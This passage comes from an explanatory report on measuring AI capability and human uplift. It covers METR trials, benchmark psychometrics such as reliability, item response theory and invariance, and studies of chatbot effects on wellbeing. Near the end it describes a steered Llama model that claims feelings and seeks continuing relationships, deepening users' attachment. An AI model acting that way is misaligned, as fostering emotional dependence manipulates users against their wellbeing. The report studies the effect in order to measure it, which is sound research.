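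This design solves several of the earlier problems. Everyone gets AI, so participants have less reason to refuse. They can't withhold a task, because METR chooses it. Counting only active human time excludes time spent waiting, and a computer can measure how fast the finished program runs. But the design is less realistic. One optimisation problem is weak evidence about the rest of a researcher's work, and participants can't use years of knowledge of their own project, as the developers in the 2025 trial could.

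The comparison also does not show how much either model helps relative to no AI. Researchers could link a series of such trials, comparing each new model with the one before, but the uncertainty would accumulate. Suppose three successive trials each find a speed-up of 1.8 times, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 2.3. Multiplying them gives an overall speed-up of 5.8 times, with an interval of about 3.8 to 9.0 if the errors are independent. The calculation also assumes that the gains carry over from one trial's tasks to the next, and each older model has to stay available long enough for the comparison.

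In June 2026, a US export control directive created a natural experiment of the same kind by cutting off all access to Fable 5 three days after the model's release. The cutoff lasted 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5, most of whom switched to Opus 4.8, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Fable 5 had scored about 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro.

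Hua measured the share of proposed code changes that developers merged into a project within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Among developers who moved to a newer Claude model at one of five other releases, the share changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. Developers were already merging about 93% of their changes before Fable 5 came out and about 95% before the other releases, so the merge rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 changes, developers had merged 95% of their own work themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied, but not how good the code was or how long it took. After access returned, only 27% of the group's changes named Fable 5, which would dilute any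 benefit.

Hua's count of merged changes per week has no upper limit. It rose by 2.4% when developers switched models, but the interval runs from a 4.9% fall to a 10.2% rise. A modest increase in merged work is possible given these data, but a large one is unlikely.

The results of METR's pilot and Hua's study can both be right. METR set a demanding problem on which a better model could keep making progress for hours, whereas Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents work the older model could already do. Which result is more relevant to a buyer depends on whether their problems are hard or routine.

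### Staggered access and other designs

Researchers could also stagger access. For example, a company could give a new model to randomly chosen teams this month and to the rest next month. People are more likely to accept a short wait than a ban, and they keep doing their own work. Assigning whole teams rather than individuals makes colleagues less likely to share the new tool with the comparison group. But the comparison ends when the last team gets access, so it cannot detect slow effects such as a loss of skill. It also requires an organisation that can hold back a model its competitors may already be using.

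METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or none of them. That removes the temptation to withhold particular tasks, but it makes people more reluctant to join and gives less precise results. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI, but they would not capture effects that take months to appear.

Other measurements need no comparison group. METR's *Notes* describe an analysis of 5,305 transcripts of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find an upper bound on how much time AI saved. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. They reported a median speedup of 3 times. Speed may overstate the benefit because people can get much faster at tasks that were hardly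 worth doing before, such as building an unnecessary dashboard.

Surveys are cheap and easy to repeat, but the 2025 trial is a strong reason to distrust their numbers. METR's staff, who know about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

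METR then studied a whole organisation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, so even this study of AI's effect on researchers relied partly on benchmark scores. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

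### Time and cost

Even a trial that people are willing to join may finish too late. In *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (2026), a post for METR, Luca Righetti describes organising Active Site's laboratory trial. The eight-week trial took a team of four more than a year, including time to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. Four new frontier models came out while it ran. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release.

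The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two biology benchmarks. Researchers can rerun a benchmark cheaply on each new model, whereas a trial needs new participants. But these benchmarks were used partly to show that models still did worse than experts, and models now beat most biology benchmarks of this kind within months. The costs may be similar when averaged over the time each remains useful for that purpose.

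Righetti considers skilled staff scarcer than money. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a running trial is fairly easy, although it requires recruiting more people or assigning fewer to each model. Righetti therefore suggests regular trials covering several models instead of a separate trial for every release.

Part of the trial may also remain useful after its models are obsolete. It established how well novices do laboratory work with the web but no AI, which experts had disagreed about, and later researchers can use that result as a baseline. They would need to check that it still holds, since the web keeps changing and later participants might have different skills.

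### How many people it takes to separate two models

The number of people needed to compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number in each group, z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the chance of detecting a real difference. For the usual 5% level and an 80% chance, these are 1.96 and 0.84, and the first bracket squared is 7.85.

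Suppose 35% of people succeed with one model and 45% with another. Then

n = 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.2475) / 0.10² ≈ 370

If the second model's rate is 38% instead, the gap is 0.03 and n rises to about 4,000. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would increase both values of n by about 70%.

| Success rates | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
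|---|---|---|
| 35% and 45% | About 370 | About 630 |
| 35% and 38% | About 4,000 | About 6,850 |

The Active Site trial had about 76 people in each group. With a baseline success rate of 35%, a trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the rate rose to about 57%. The Active Site trial cost an average of about $12,400 per participant, so at the same rate a trial with 4,000 people per group would cost about $100 million. The real cost would be lower because much of it is fixed, but thousands of novices would still need laboratory space for weeks.

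Better designs need fewer people. If each person does one task with each model, in random order, differences between people matter less. With a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two results, the trial needs a quarter as many people, or about 2,000 in total to tell 35% from 38%. Researchers must then make sure that what people learn on the first task does not distort their results on the second. Measuring a quantity, such as time or the quality of the work, can also reveal differences that pass-or-fail scoring misses.

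Studies with people will still be poor at ranking models that perform similarly, especially if the gap between models shrinks once people use them, as it did in ChatBench. An automated test can compare two models on the same 4,000 questions without recruiting anyone.

### Who takes part

The people who join a study may respond to AI differently from those it is meant to represent. METR's first trial covered 16 experts working on their own projects. About 2% of the people METR emailed answered its survey, and about 70% of all respondents were paid. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to a model, although photographs of a failing experiment might have helped the model find the problem. The same model might look more useful a year later just because people had learned to upload photographs.

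*Principles and Guidelines* recommends recording people's skill at the task and their experience with AI, and deciding before the trial which groups to compare. It also advises researchers to state each result for a particular population, task, system and period. Recruiting participants who match the intended users and giving them time to practise also help. Statistical weighting can correct for too few beginners in the sample, but not for people who will not take part.

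### Changes to the model during a study

A company can change a model or the software around it without telling the researchers, so participants who start in March and those who start in May may use different systems under the same name. Hua's study ran into a related problem when a fault lowered the quality of Claude Code between 16 and 20 April 2026, just after Opus 4.7 came out. The fault also affected Opus 4.6, but a comparison of the weeks before and after the release would make the drop look like an effect of the new model.

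The best protection is to fix the exact version of the model and its settings, and to keep records of its outputs. Researchers who have to study a consumer product can detect changes by giving it the same test questions every day. Running the old and new models at the same time also helps, since a fault in shared software then affects both groups. However, by the end of a long study, the fixed version may no longer be the one the public uses.

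### Judging work beyond the judge's skill

Someone has to judge whether the work people produce with AI is good, and the users may not be able to. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged even their own speed. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people chose among the models' medical suggestions little better than at random.

Experts can find faults that both users and automatic tests miss. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. But experts need to see the work itself. In one design task in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, so the picture didn't show how good its 3D model was.

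Using a language model as the judge saves expensive expert time, but the judge has to be checked against people again whenever the models being tested change. Benchmarks need the same maintenance. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opened the finished files and decided whether a client would accept them. It adjusted the judge until its decisions on four earlier AI systems matched the human acceptance rate of 3.3%, but the judge then accepted far too much of the two newest models' work.

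Researchers can rely less on judgement by choosing outcomes that anyone can verify, such as how fast a program runs or whether a patient recovers. Where no such outcome exists, several experts should grade the work without knowing whether AI helped to produce it. If the experts can't judge the work, researchers may have to wait to see whether it succeeds in practice, and by then the model may have been replaced.

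## What measurement theory in psychology adds

Anyone who repeats a study on a new generation of AI also has to know whether the scores still mean the same thing. Psychologists have long dealt with this problem because they cannot observe intelligence, anxiety or confidence directly. They treat each as a construct and infer it from recorded behaviour, usually answers to a set of questions.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, describe how psychologists build a personality test. They start from a theory, such as the theory that personality has five main traits. They write questions whose answers should depend on each trait, and give them to a sample of the people the test is meant for, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. They then estimate how strongly each answer depends on the trait,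 replace weak questions and try again. In the simplest model,

X = α + λξ + ε

where X is a person's answer to one question, ξ is the person's level of the trait, and ε is random noise. The intercept α sets the general level of the answers. The loading λ is the amount by which the expected answer rises for each extra unit of the trait.

### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers and not from random error:

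reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Psychologists estimate a test's reliability by giving it twice, comparing two halves of it, or checking whether different markers agree. The result depends on who takes the test. Suppose the random error in a benchmark's scores has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Across many models of all sizes, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 100 / (100 + 0.49), or 0.995. Among a few leading models on the same benchmark, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, it is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.49), or 0.34, so about two-thirds of the variation in their scores is noise.

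A high reliability figure can mislead someone choosing between leading models. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, randomly split 1,000 publicly available models into two halves and used each half to estimate the difficulty of every MMLU question. The two sets of estimates implied a reliability of 0.996 for the questions' difficulty, not for the models' scores. In seven pairs of duplicate models, the two models' total scores were within 0.1% of each other, but their ranks differed by up to 11 places.

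### Evidence for validity, applied to MMLU

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a claim about a construct should rest on a network of predictions. For instance, people with a diagnosis of depression should score high on a personality test's negative emotion scale. Sühr and colleagues explain that a successful prediction is stronger evidence if it would have been unlikely without the theory. Samuel Messick later argued that the consequences of using a test are also part of its validity.

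Evidence about content concerns whether the questions cover the construct. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average gives law almost six times the weight. Sühr and colleagues see no reason why law should be a better sign of general intelligence than chemistry. An earlier audit estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's answer labels were wrong.

Evidence about structure concerns whether the questions measure one ability or several. Paquin and Jain estimated one ability for science and mathematics and another for all other subjects, and found that the two correlated at 0.965. They conclude that MMLU mixes separable abilities, and their two-ability model predicted held-out answers better. But a correlation this high means one score describes most models well. The exceptions were mainly models tuned for reasoning, which did relatively better in science and mathematics.

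Tests of the same construct should agree with each other (convergent evidence) more than they agree with tests of different constructs (discriminant evidence). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that were saturated or format-sensitive, and analysed the other 48. A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark ranked the models about as similarly as two benchmarks of the same kind did. If MMLU behaves like the others, a high MMLU score is good evidence that a model is capable in general but poor evidence that knowledge is its particular strength.

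The same analysis can show that a benchmark measures something other than what it is meant to measure. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by accuracy on BBQ gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. They also found that benchmarks graded by a language model resembled each other more than benchmarks of the same concept did.

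Agreement with other benchmarks cannot establish what MMLU measures, since they could all reflect something else, such as how much computation went into training. Predictive evidence helps because it compares scores with outcomes outside the tests. For MMLU this evidence is modest, since in ChatBench a model's own accuracy on a question only loosely predicted how well people did with its help.

Paquin and Jain also found that 22% of the 50 models with the highest total scores were not among the 50 best in science and mathematics, so a laboratory choosing a model by total score could pick badly. Most of this difference is due to the science test being shorter, because random sets of questions of the same length displaced 14.4% of the top 50.

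### From a broad idea to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt a framework from political science that has four levels:

1. The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to an idea.
2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition, which links the idea to things people can observe.
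3. The measurement instruments are the procedures that produce scores, such as questions, instructions for annotators and scoring rules.
4. The measurements are the scores themselves, which researchers must check for validity before they use them.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. People disagree about what demeans someone, so the researchers first choose the groups to study and define demeaning text by particular patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. They then train annotators to count these patterns in a system's outputs, and add up the counts. A person with a disability might object that the definition leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". Better annotators would not resolve this objection, because it is about the definition.

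Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the instrument. The MATH benchmark refers to "problem-solving abilities", and FrontierMath refers to AI's possible contributions to mathematical research, yet people cite both as tests of mathematical reasoning. The two benchmarks could rank models differently even if neither is faulty.

Human-centred evaluators can make the same mistake. "Reliance on AI" could mean how often people consult a system, how often they accept its wrong advice, or how much worse they do without it. When a better model is released, people might consult it more often but accept wrong advice less often. A researcher who had not chosen a definition could then report either that reliance had risen or that it had fallen.

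In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found weak definitions and evidence across the field. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity, and 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Experts who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

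Tests written for people can also contain assumptions that don't suit a model. AIME, a school mathematics contest that bans calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a model's score is a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers. In their review, Bean and colleagues recommend, among other things, that benchmark developers sample questions to represent the whole task, test separately for skills they don't mean to measure, and analyse the errors models make. They judge GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but want more evidence before anyone treats the score as a measure of logical reasoning, since the problems also test reading and arithmetic.

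### Saturation, question by question

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker on one scale. In the two-parameter model, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, P is one half. The discrimination a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. The information a question provides about ability is

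I = a²P(1 − P)

Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

Take a question with a = 1.5 and b = 0. A model of ability 0 answers it correctly half the time, so the question gives 2.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.56 units of information. A model of ability 3 answers it correctly 98.9% of the time, so the question gives only about 0.024 units. The table shows the effect on a test of 100 such questions.

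| | Ability 0 | Ability 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 50% | 98.9% |
| Expected score if ability were 0.5 higher | 67.9% | 99.5% |
| Information from 100 questions | 56 | 2.4 |
| Standard error of estimated ability | 0.13 | 0.64 |

The same improvement in ability adds 18 points to the score in the middle of the scale and less than one point near the top. Questions that discriminate more sharply between ability levels make this worse. With discrimination a = 3, the question is four times as informative at ability 0, but at ability 3 it gives about 0.001 units of information.

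Item information can also help separate saturation from stagnation, which the saturation index cannot do. If the best models tie on questions that still provide plenty of information, their abilities are probably similar and the benchmark has stagnated, but if the questions provide almost none, their abilities could differ considerably. The formula is symmetrical, so a test that is far too hard is as uninformative as one that is far too easy. ARC-AGI-1 was close to being too hard to be informative before reasoning models arrived.

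Real benchmarks show the same loss of information. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that, by the usual estimate, a large share of questions gave almost no information about the weakest and strongest models, although allowing for uncertainty about each question's difficulty reduced the problem. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that many questions no longer challenged 72 models released after June 2024. On a few questions, models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse than weaker models, which can indicate a faulty question. These checks require evaluators to publish every model's result on every question.

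### Item banks, adaptive tests and new norms

Organisations that test people over many years keep an item bank, a large stock of questions with estimated difficulties. A computer can use the bank to give each person an adaptive test, a procedure that *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes and applies to language models. After each answer, the computer updates its estimate of the person's ability and picks the question that would give the most information at that level. It stops when the uncertainty in the estimate is small enough.

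Adaptive testing can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. If every question has a discrimination (a) of 1.5, measuring a model of ability 3 with a standard error of 0.32 takes about 18 questions of difficulty 3, or about 410 of difficulty 0. But an adaptive test can only choose from the questions in its bank. If the bank has nothing harder than difficulty 0, the test will be long and imprecise for the best models.

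When testers add harder questions and estimate the scale from new test-takers, its zero point changes. They correct for this by linking the new scale to the old one, usually by including some old questions in the new test. Suppose the shared questions have an average difficulty of 2.0 on the old scale and −0.5 on the new one. If the two scales have the same unit, adding 2.5 converts new results to the old scale, so an ability of 0.8 becomes 3.3. Joined capability indices use the same principle. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) points out that the link contains error and that shared questions never behave exactly the same way in both tests.

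Leakage makes linking harder for AI than for people. If the shared questions have leaked into the newer models' training data, they will seem easier than they are, perhaps with an average difficulty of −1.5 instead of −0.5. The tester would then add 3.5 instead of 2.5 and overstate the newer models' progress by one unit.

Intelligence test scores have also risen, by about three points a decade in many countries during much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Publishers respond by renorming, which means testing a new sample of the population and setting its average to 100. After three decades of this rise, an average person would score about 109 on the old norms and 100 on the new ones. Renorming changes what a score is compared with but does not make the test harder, so a saturated benchmark would still be saturated if the leading models' average were set to 100 every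 year.

Human test-takers also have the advantage of being a population that changes slowly. The models that researchers use to estimate the difficulty of test items may be obsolete within a year, and a different set of models may give different estimates.

### General scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to build scales that do not depend on which models took the test. They wrote rules for rating, from 0 to "5 or more", how much a question demands of a model on each of 18 dimensions, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. GPT-4o applied the rules to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

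Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a dimension as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, measured on questions where no other demand is higher. For Llama 3.1 405B, ability in natural science was 4.3 and average accuracy on the relevant questions was 62%. They calculate that repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

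They also used the ratings to predict whether each of 15 models would answer a given question correctly. They scored the method by how often it gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on tasks left out of the method's training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A fine-tuned language model did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

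The study appeared in Nature in April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that the study also helps explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason, because their tests demand different levels of the same abilities.

The scales that Zhou and colleagues describe as non-saturating have no upper limit, but their questions can still saturate. The best models often succeeded at level 5, and there were few harder questions to test them on. To estimate abilities above that level, the researchers assumed a success rate of zero at level 20 and gave this assumption half the weight in fitting each curve. Estimates above level 5 therefore depend partly on this assumption, and comparing much stronger models would require harder questions, as with any other test.

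### Whether a score means the same thing for a new kind of model

Measurement invariance is the requirement that a test work in the same way for different groups. Sühr and colleagues give the psychologist William Meredith's definition from 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of scores X, ξ is the construct, y is a particular level of it, and g is a group. In words, people with the same level of the construct should have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. The groups may still have different average scores, because one group may really have more of the construct.

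Asking whether a test measures the same thing in older and newer kinds of model is a precise way of asking whether it survives a change of paradigm. Saturation is a separate problem, because a test can still measure the same thing when every new model scores 99%. A test can also separate new models well while measuring different things in them, as Humanity's Last Exam does when one model relies on memory and another can search the web.

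*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether invariance held when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. On METR's tasks, progress seemed to have shifted to harder work. Success on tasks that take people 15 to 60 minutes had been rising by 6 percentage points a year, and then rose by 37. A statistical model with one rising ability and fixed task difficulties predicted a rise of 39 points, because tasks of that length had reached the steep part of the curve relating ability to success. The jump could therefore be explained without assuming that the newer models had a different kind of ability. The statistical model underpredicted progress only on tasks of more than four hours, where it predicted a rise of 13 points a year and the actual rise was 21.

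Scaffolds had changed along with the models, so Meng and colleagues turned to LiveCodeBench, which uses programming-contest problems and no scaffold. They estimated the ability of 66 models from the easy and medium problems, then compared those estimates with the models' results on the hard ones. Newer models solved about 25% of the hard problems, more than the 18% or so expected from their estimated ability, so invariance failed slightly. The size of the effect is uncertain, since it falls to about a third of that size without OpenAI's models, and the effect may not apply outside competitive programming.

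On this evidence, one automated scale covered the move from chat to reasoning models fairly well. The move to agents is harder to check because almost nobody has run old and new models with the same scaffold. Meng and colleagues found only one newer model that had been run on METR's longest tasks with the same scaffold as the older ones.

Invariance can fail badly even when the questions seem the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated benchmark questions with the English originals. On average, 31.8% of a language's translated MMLU questions were significantly easier or harder than models' overall ability in that language implied. In Swahili, the figure was 69%.

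### Tests built for people

Sühr and colleagues object to giving AI models tests of human intelligence or personality and interpreting the results as human traits. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists have validated these tests only on people, and the trait being tested may not exist in a model.

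A model that gives the same answer to every question can appear to have a human personality. Many questionnaires reverse the scoring of some questions, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to everything and half of the questions are reversed. Its answers to the reversed questions count as 2, so its average is 3, close to the human average on many traits. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models personality and risk-preference tests and concluded that the profiles came mostly from the tests, not from the models.

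The objection is strong for personality and for broad claims about intelligence. It is weaker for narrow claims about performance, since whether a program runs correctly doesn't depend on who wrote it. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, and they want researchers to use psychology's methods to build new tests for AI.

Most of the objection disappears when the evaluation measures people. A questionnaire about anxiety or a test of unaided programming skill is still given to the kind of test-taker it was designed for, even when the AI system changes. This is measurement theory's best argument for the durability of human-centred evaluation, although it shows only that the scores keep their meaning, not that they can separate the best systems.

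AI use could still break invariance by changing how people answer. Someone taking a reasoning test at home might ask a chatbot, and the score would then measure the person and the chatbot together. People's standards may also shift. Suppose a trial asks participants to rate their confidence in solving problems alone, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those with AI start comparing themselves with the system, so they rate themselves 0.4 points lower at the same level of real confidence. In the model at the start of this section, α has fallen by 0.4. The trial would appear to show that AI reduced confidence even if it had no such effect. Random assignment would not prevent this error, because access to the AI caused the change in standards.

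Researchers can look for the problem by estimating α and λ separately for people with and without AI. If only a few questions behave differently, they can compare the groups on the rest. If all the answers have shifted by the same amount, they cannot tell from the statistics whether people's standards or their confidence changed, and need a measure that doesn't depend on self-rating, such as how many problems people attempt before asking for help.

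## Combining studies of people with automated tests

Automated tests are quick enough to run on every new model, while studies of people can show whether a model's behaviour affects anyone. Researchers can combine the two by using a study of people to find which behaviours matter, then an automated test to look for those behaviours in later models.

### Designing the study

*Beyond Static AI Evaluations* divides study design into three stages and applies them to hiring, where a manager might rely too heavily on a model's opinion of a candidate. The paper proposes the hiring study as an illustration and reports no results.

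The researcher first chooses a question and a comparison. The question might be how often managers accept bad advice, or whether they still accept it after the software reminds them to check. The hiring study measures the risk a model adds to ordinary human decisions, so its comparison group is managers who decide without a model.

The next stage is to describe how people would use the system. A survey first records the managers' technical knowledge, which varies. The model then summarises applications for them, finds information about the candidate and the job, and scores how likely the candidate is to succeed. The paper names five versions of Meta's Llama, all now obsolete, but a researcher could replace them and keep the rest of the design. Testing an agent that filled the post by itself would require a different study design, because the manager would be delegating the decision instead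 of taking advice.

The researcher then chooses what to measure. The main behavioural measure in the hiring study is the weight of advice, which is usually defined as

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (model's rating − first rating)

Suppose a manager gives a candidate a 40% chance of success, the model estimates 80%, and the manager changes the rating to 70%. The manager moved 30 of the 40 percentage points towards the model's estimate, so the weight given to its advice is 0.75. The study would calculate this weight separately for cases where the model was right and where it was wrong. An overall average may not distinguish managers who rely on the model sensibly, giving a weight of 0.8 to good advice and 0.2 to bad advice, from managers who give 0.5 to both.

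The study also includes the Decision Regret Scale, a questionnaire that measures how strongly people believe another choice would have been better. Its developers validated it on medical decisions, so a researcher would need to check that it works for hiring. Managers may also feel no regret until they see how the new employee performs.

The comparison group can show whether managers with a model make worse decisions or regret them more. Researchers can't calculate a weight of advice for this group, because its members receive no advice. It is also hard to judge whether the model was right, because an employer learns how well applicants perform only if it hires them.

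### What each method adds

Randomly assigning managers to the two groups lets a researcher attribute a difference in their decisions to the model. But it also removes people's choice about whether to use AI, which can affect the outcome. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), based on a four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT, reports that the advantage of AI emotional support depended on people having chosen it.

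Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before seeing the data. The hiring study lists six kinds of measure. Even if two models had identical effects on all six, a researcher testing each at the 5% level would have about a 26% chance of finding at least one significant difference, assuming the measures were independent. Naming the main measure in advance would prevent the researcher from presenting that chance result as the main finding. But preregistration can't make a poor measure valid. Researchers can also record experts' predictions in advance. Doing so for the Active Site laboratory trial made it clear how far the result differed from what the experts expected.

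Long-term field studies can detect changes that take months to appear, but many participants drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and about a year later only 439 (37.1%) answered again. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The study found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with people. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing participants, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people dropped out. Participants chose for themselves whether to use a companion, so other changes in their lives could explain part of the association.

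Usage logs record what people do without an experimenter's instructions, and surveys add how they feel about it. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in over 3 million conversations, without any person reading them. They also collected 4,076 survey responses, which they could link to users' accounts. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so a trial with a few hundred ordinary participants might include hardly any such users. But people chose whether to answer the survey, and logs alone can't establish whether heavy use causes distress or distressed people use the system more.

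Interviews and observation can suggest why an effect occurs. A researcher could ask hiring managers to think aloud as they read the model's score, and might learn that the managers accept it because they have no time to read the application. A dozen interviews would be too few to show how common this is, but they could give the researcher a hypothesis to test in a trial.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

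*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation.

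On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial scores. These are correlations, because participants decided how long to talk. For the same amount of use, participants with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text, but this advantage disappeared at high levels of use. That comparison may also be biased, because it adjusts for daily use, which the assigned condition itself affected. People spent 6.16 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.35 with text.

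Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled the model's behaviour more precisely. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), altered the internal calculations of Llama 3.1 70B to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in a continuing relationship, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions and asked them to talk to it every weekday for four weeks. About 89% completed the study.

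| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | 11 points higher out of 100 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health | No difference (95% interval −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations) |
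| Social health | 0.04 standard deviations higher (−0.02 to +0.10) |

The warm versions became less appealing over time but still left people more attached. The narrow intervals make a large average effect on health over four weeks unlikely, but they don't rule out harm to a few vulnerable people or harm that takes longer to develop.

Kirk and colleagues also gave 1,506 other people a single conversation. A month later, the warm versions had made no significant difference to this group's intention to seek AI companionship. A one-session study would have found that people liked a warm model, but would have missed the growing attachment.

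### From a slow study to a quick test

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracing a chain from a model's properties to its behaviour and then to the effect on people. Once an experiment has established the last link, researchers can test new models for the behaviour alone. The scheme has four steps:

1. Researchers vary one behaviour of a model in an experiment and measure what happens to people.
2. If the behaviour has an effect, they write an automated test for it.
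3. They run the test on each new model.
4. From time to time, they repeat the experiment with a newer model to check that the behaviour still has the same effect.

In the hiring case, an experiment might find that managers follow wrong advice more often when the model gives a score without reasons. An automated test could then count how often each new model leaves out the reasons.

Kirk and colleagues carried out the first three steps. They gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. The average rose by 0.95 points a year. They then matched these scores to the versions used in the trial, on a scale where 0 is the unaltered Llama model and 1 is the warmest version. The typical 2025 model was at 0.28, and attachment in the trial peaked at 0.5.

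Because of this peak, a higher score on the quick test may not mean more harm. A developer that moved a model from 0.5 to 1 would raise its relationship-seeking score, but the trial suggests that users would become less attached, because many disliked the warmest version. An evaluator therefore has to use the whole curve from the trial.

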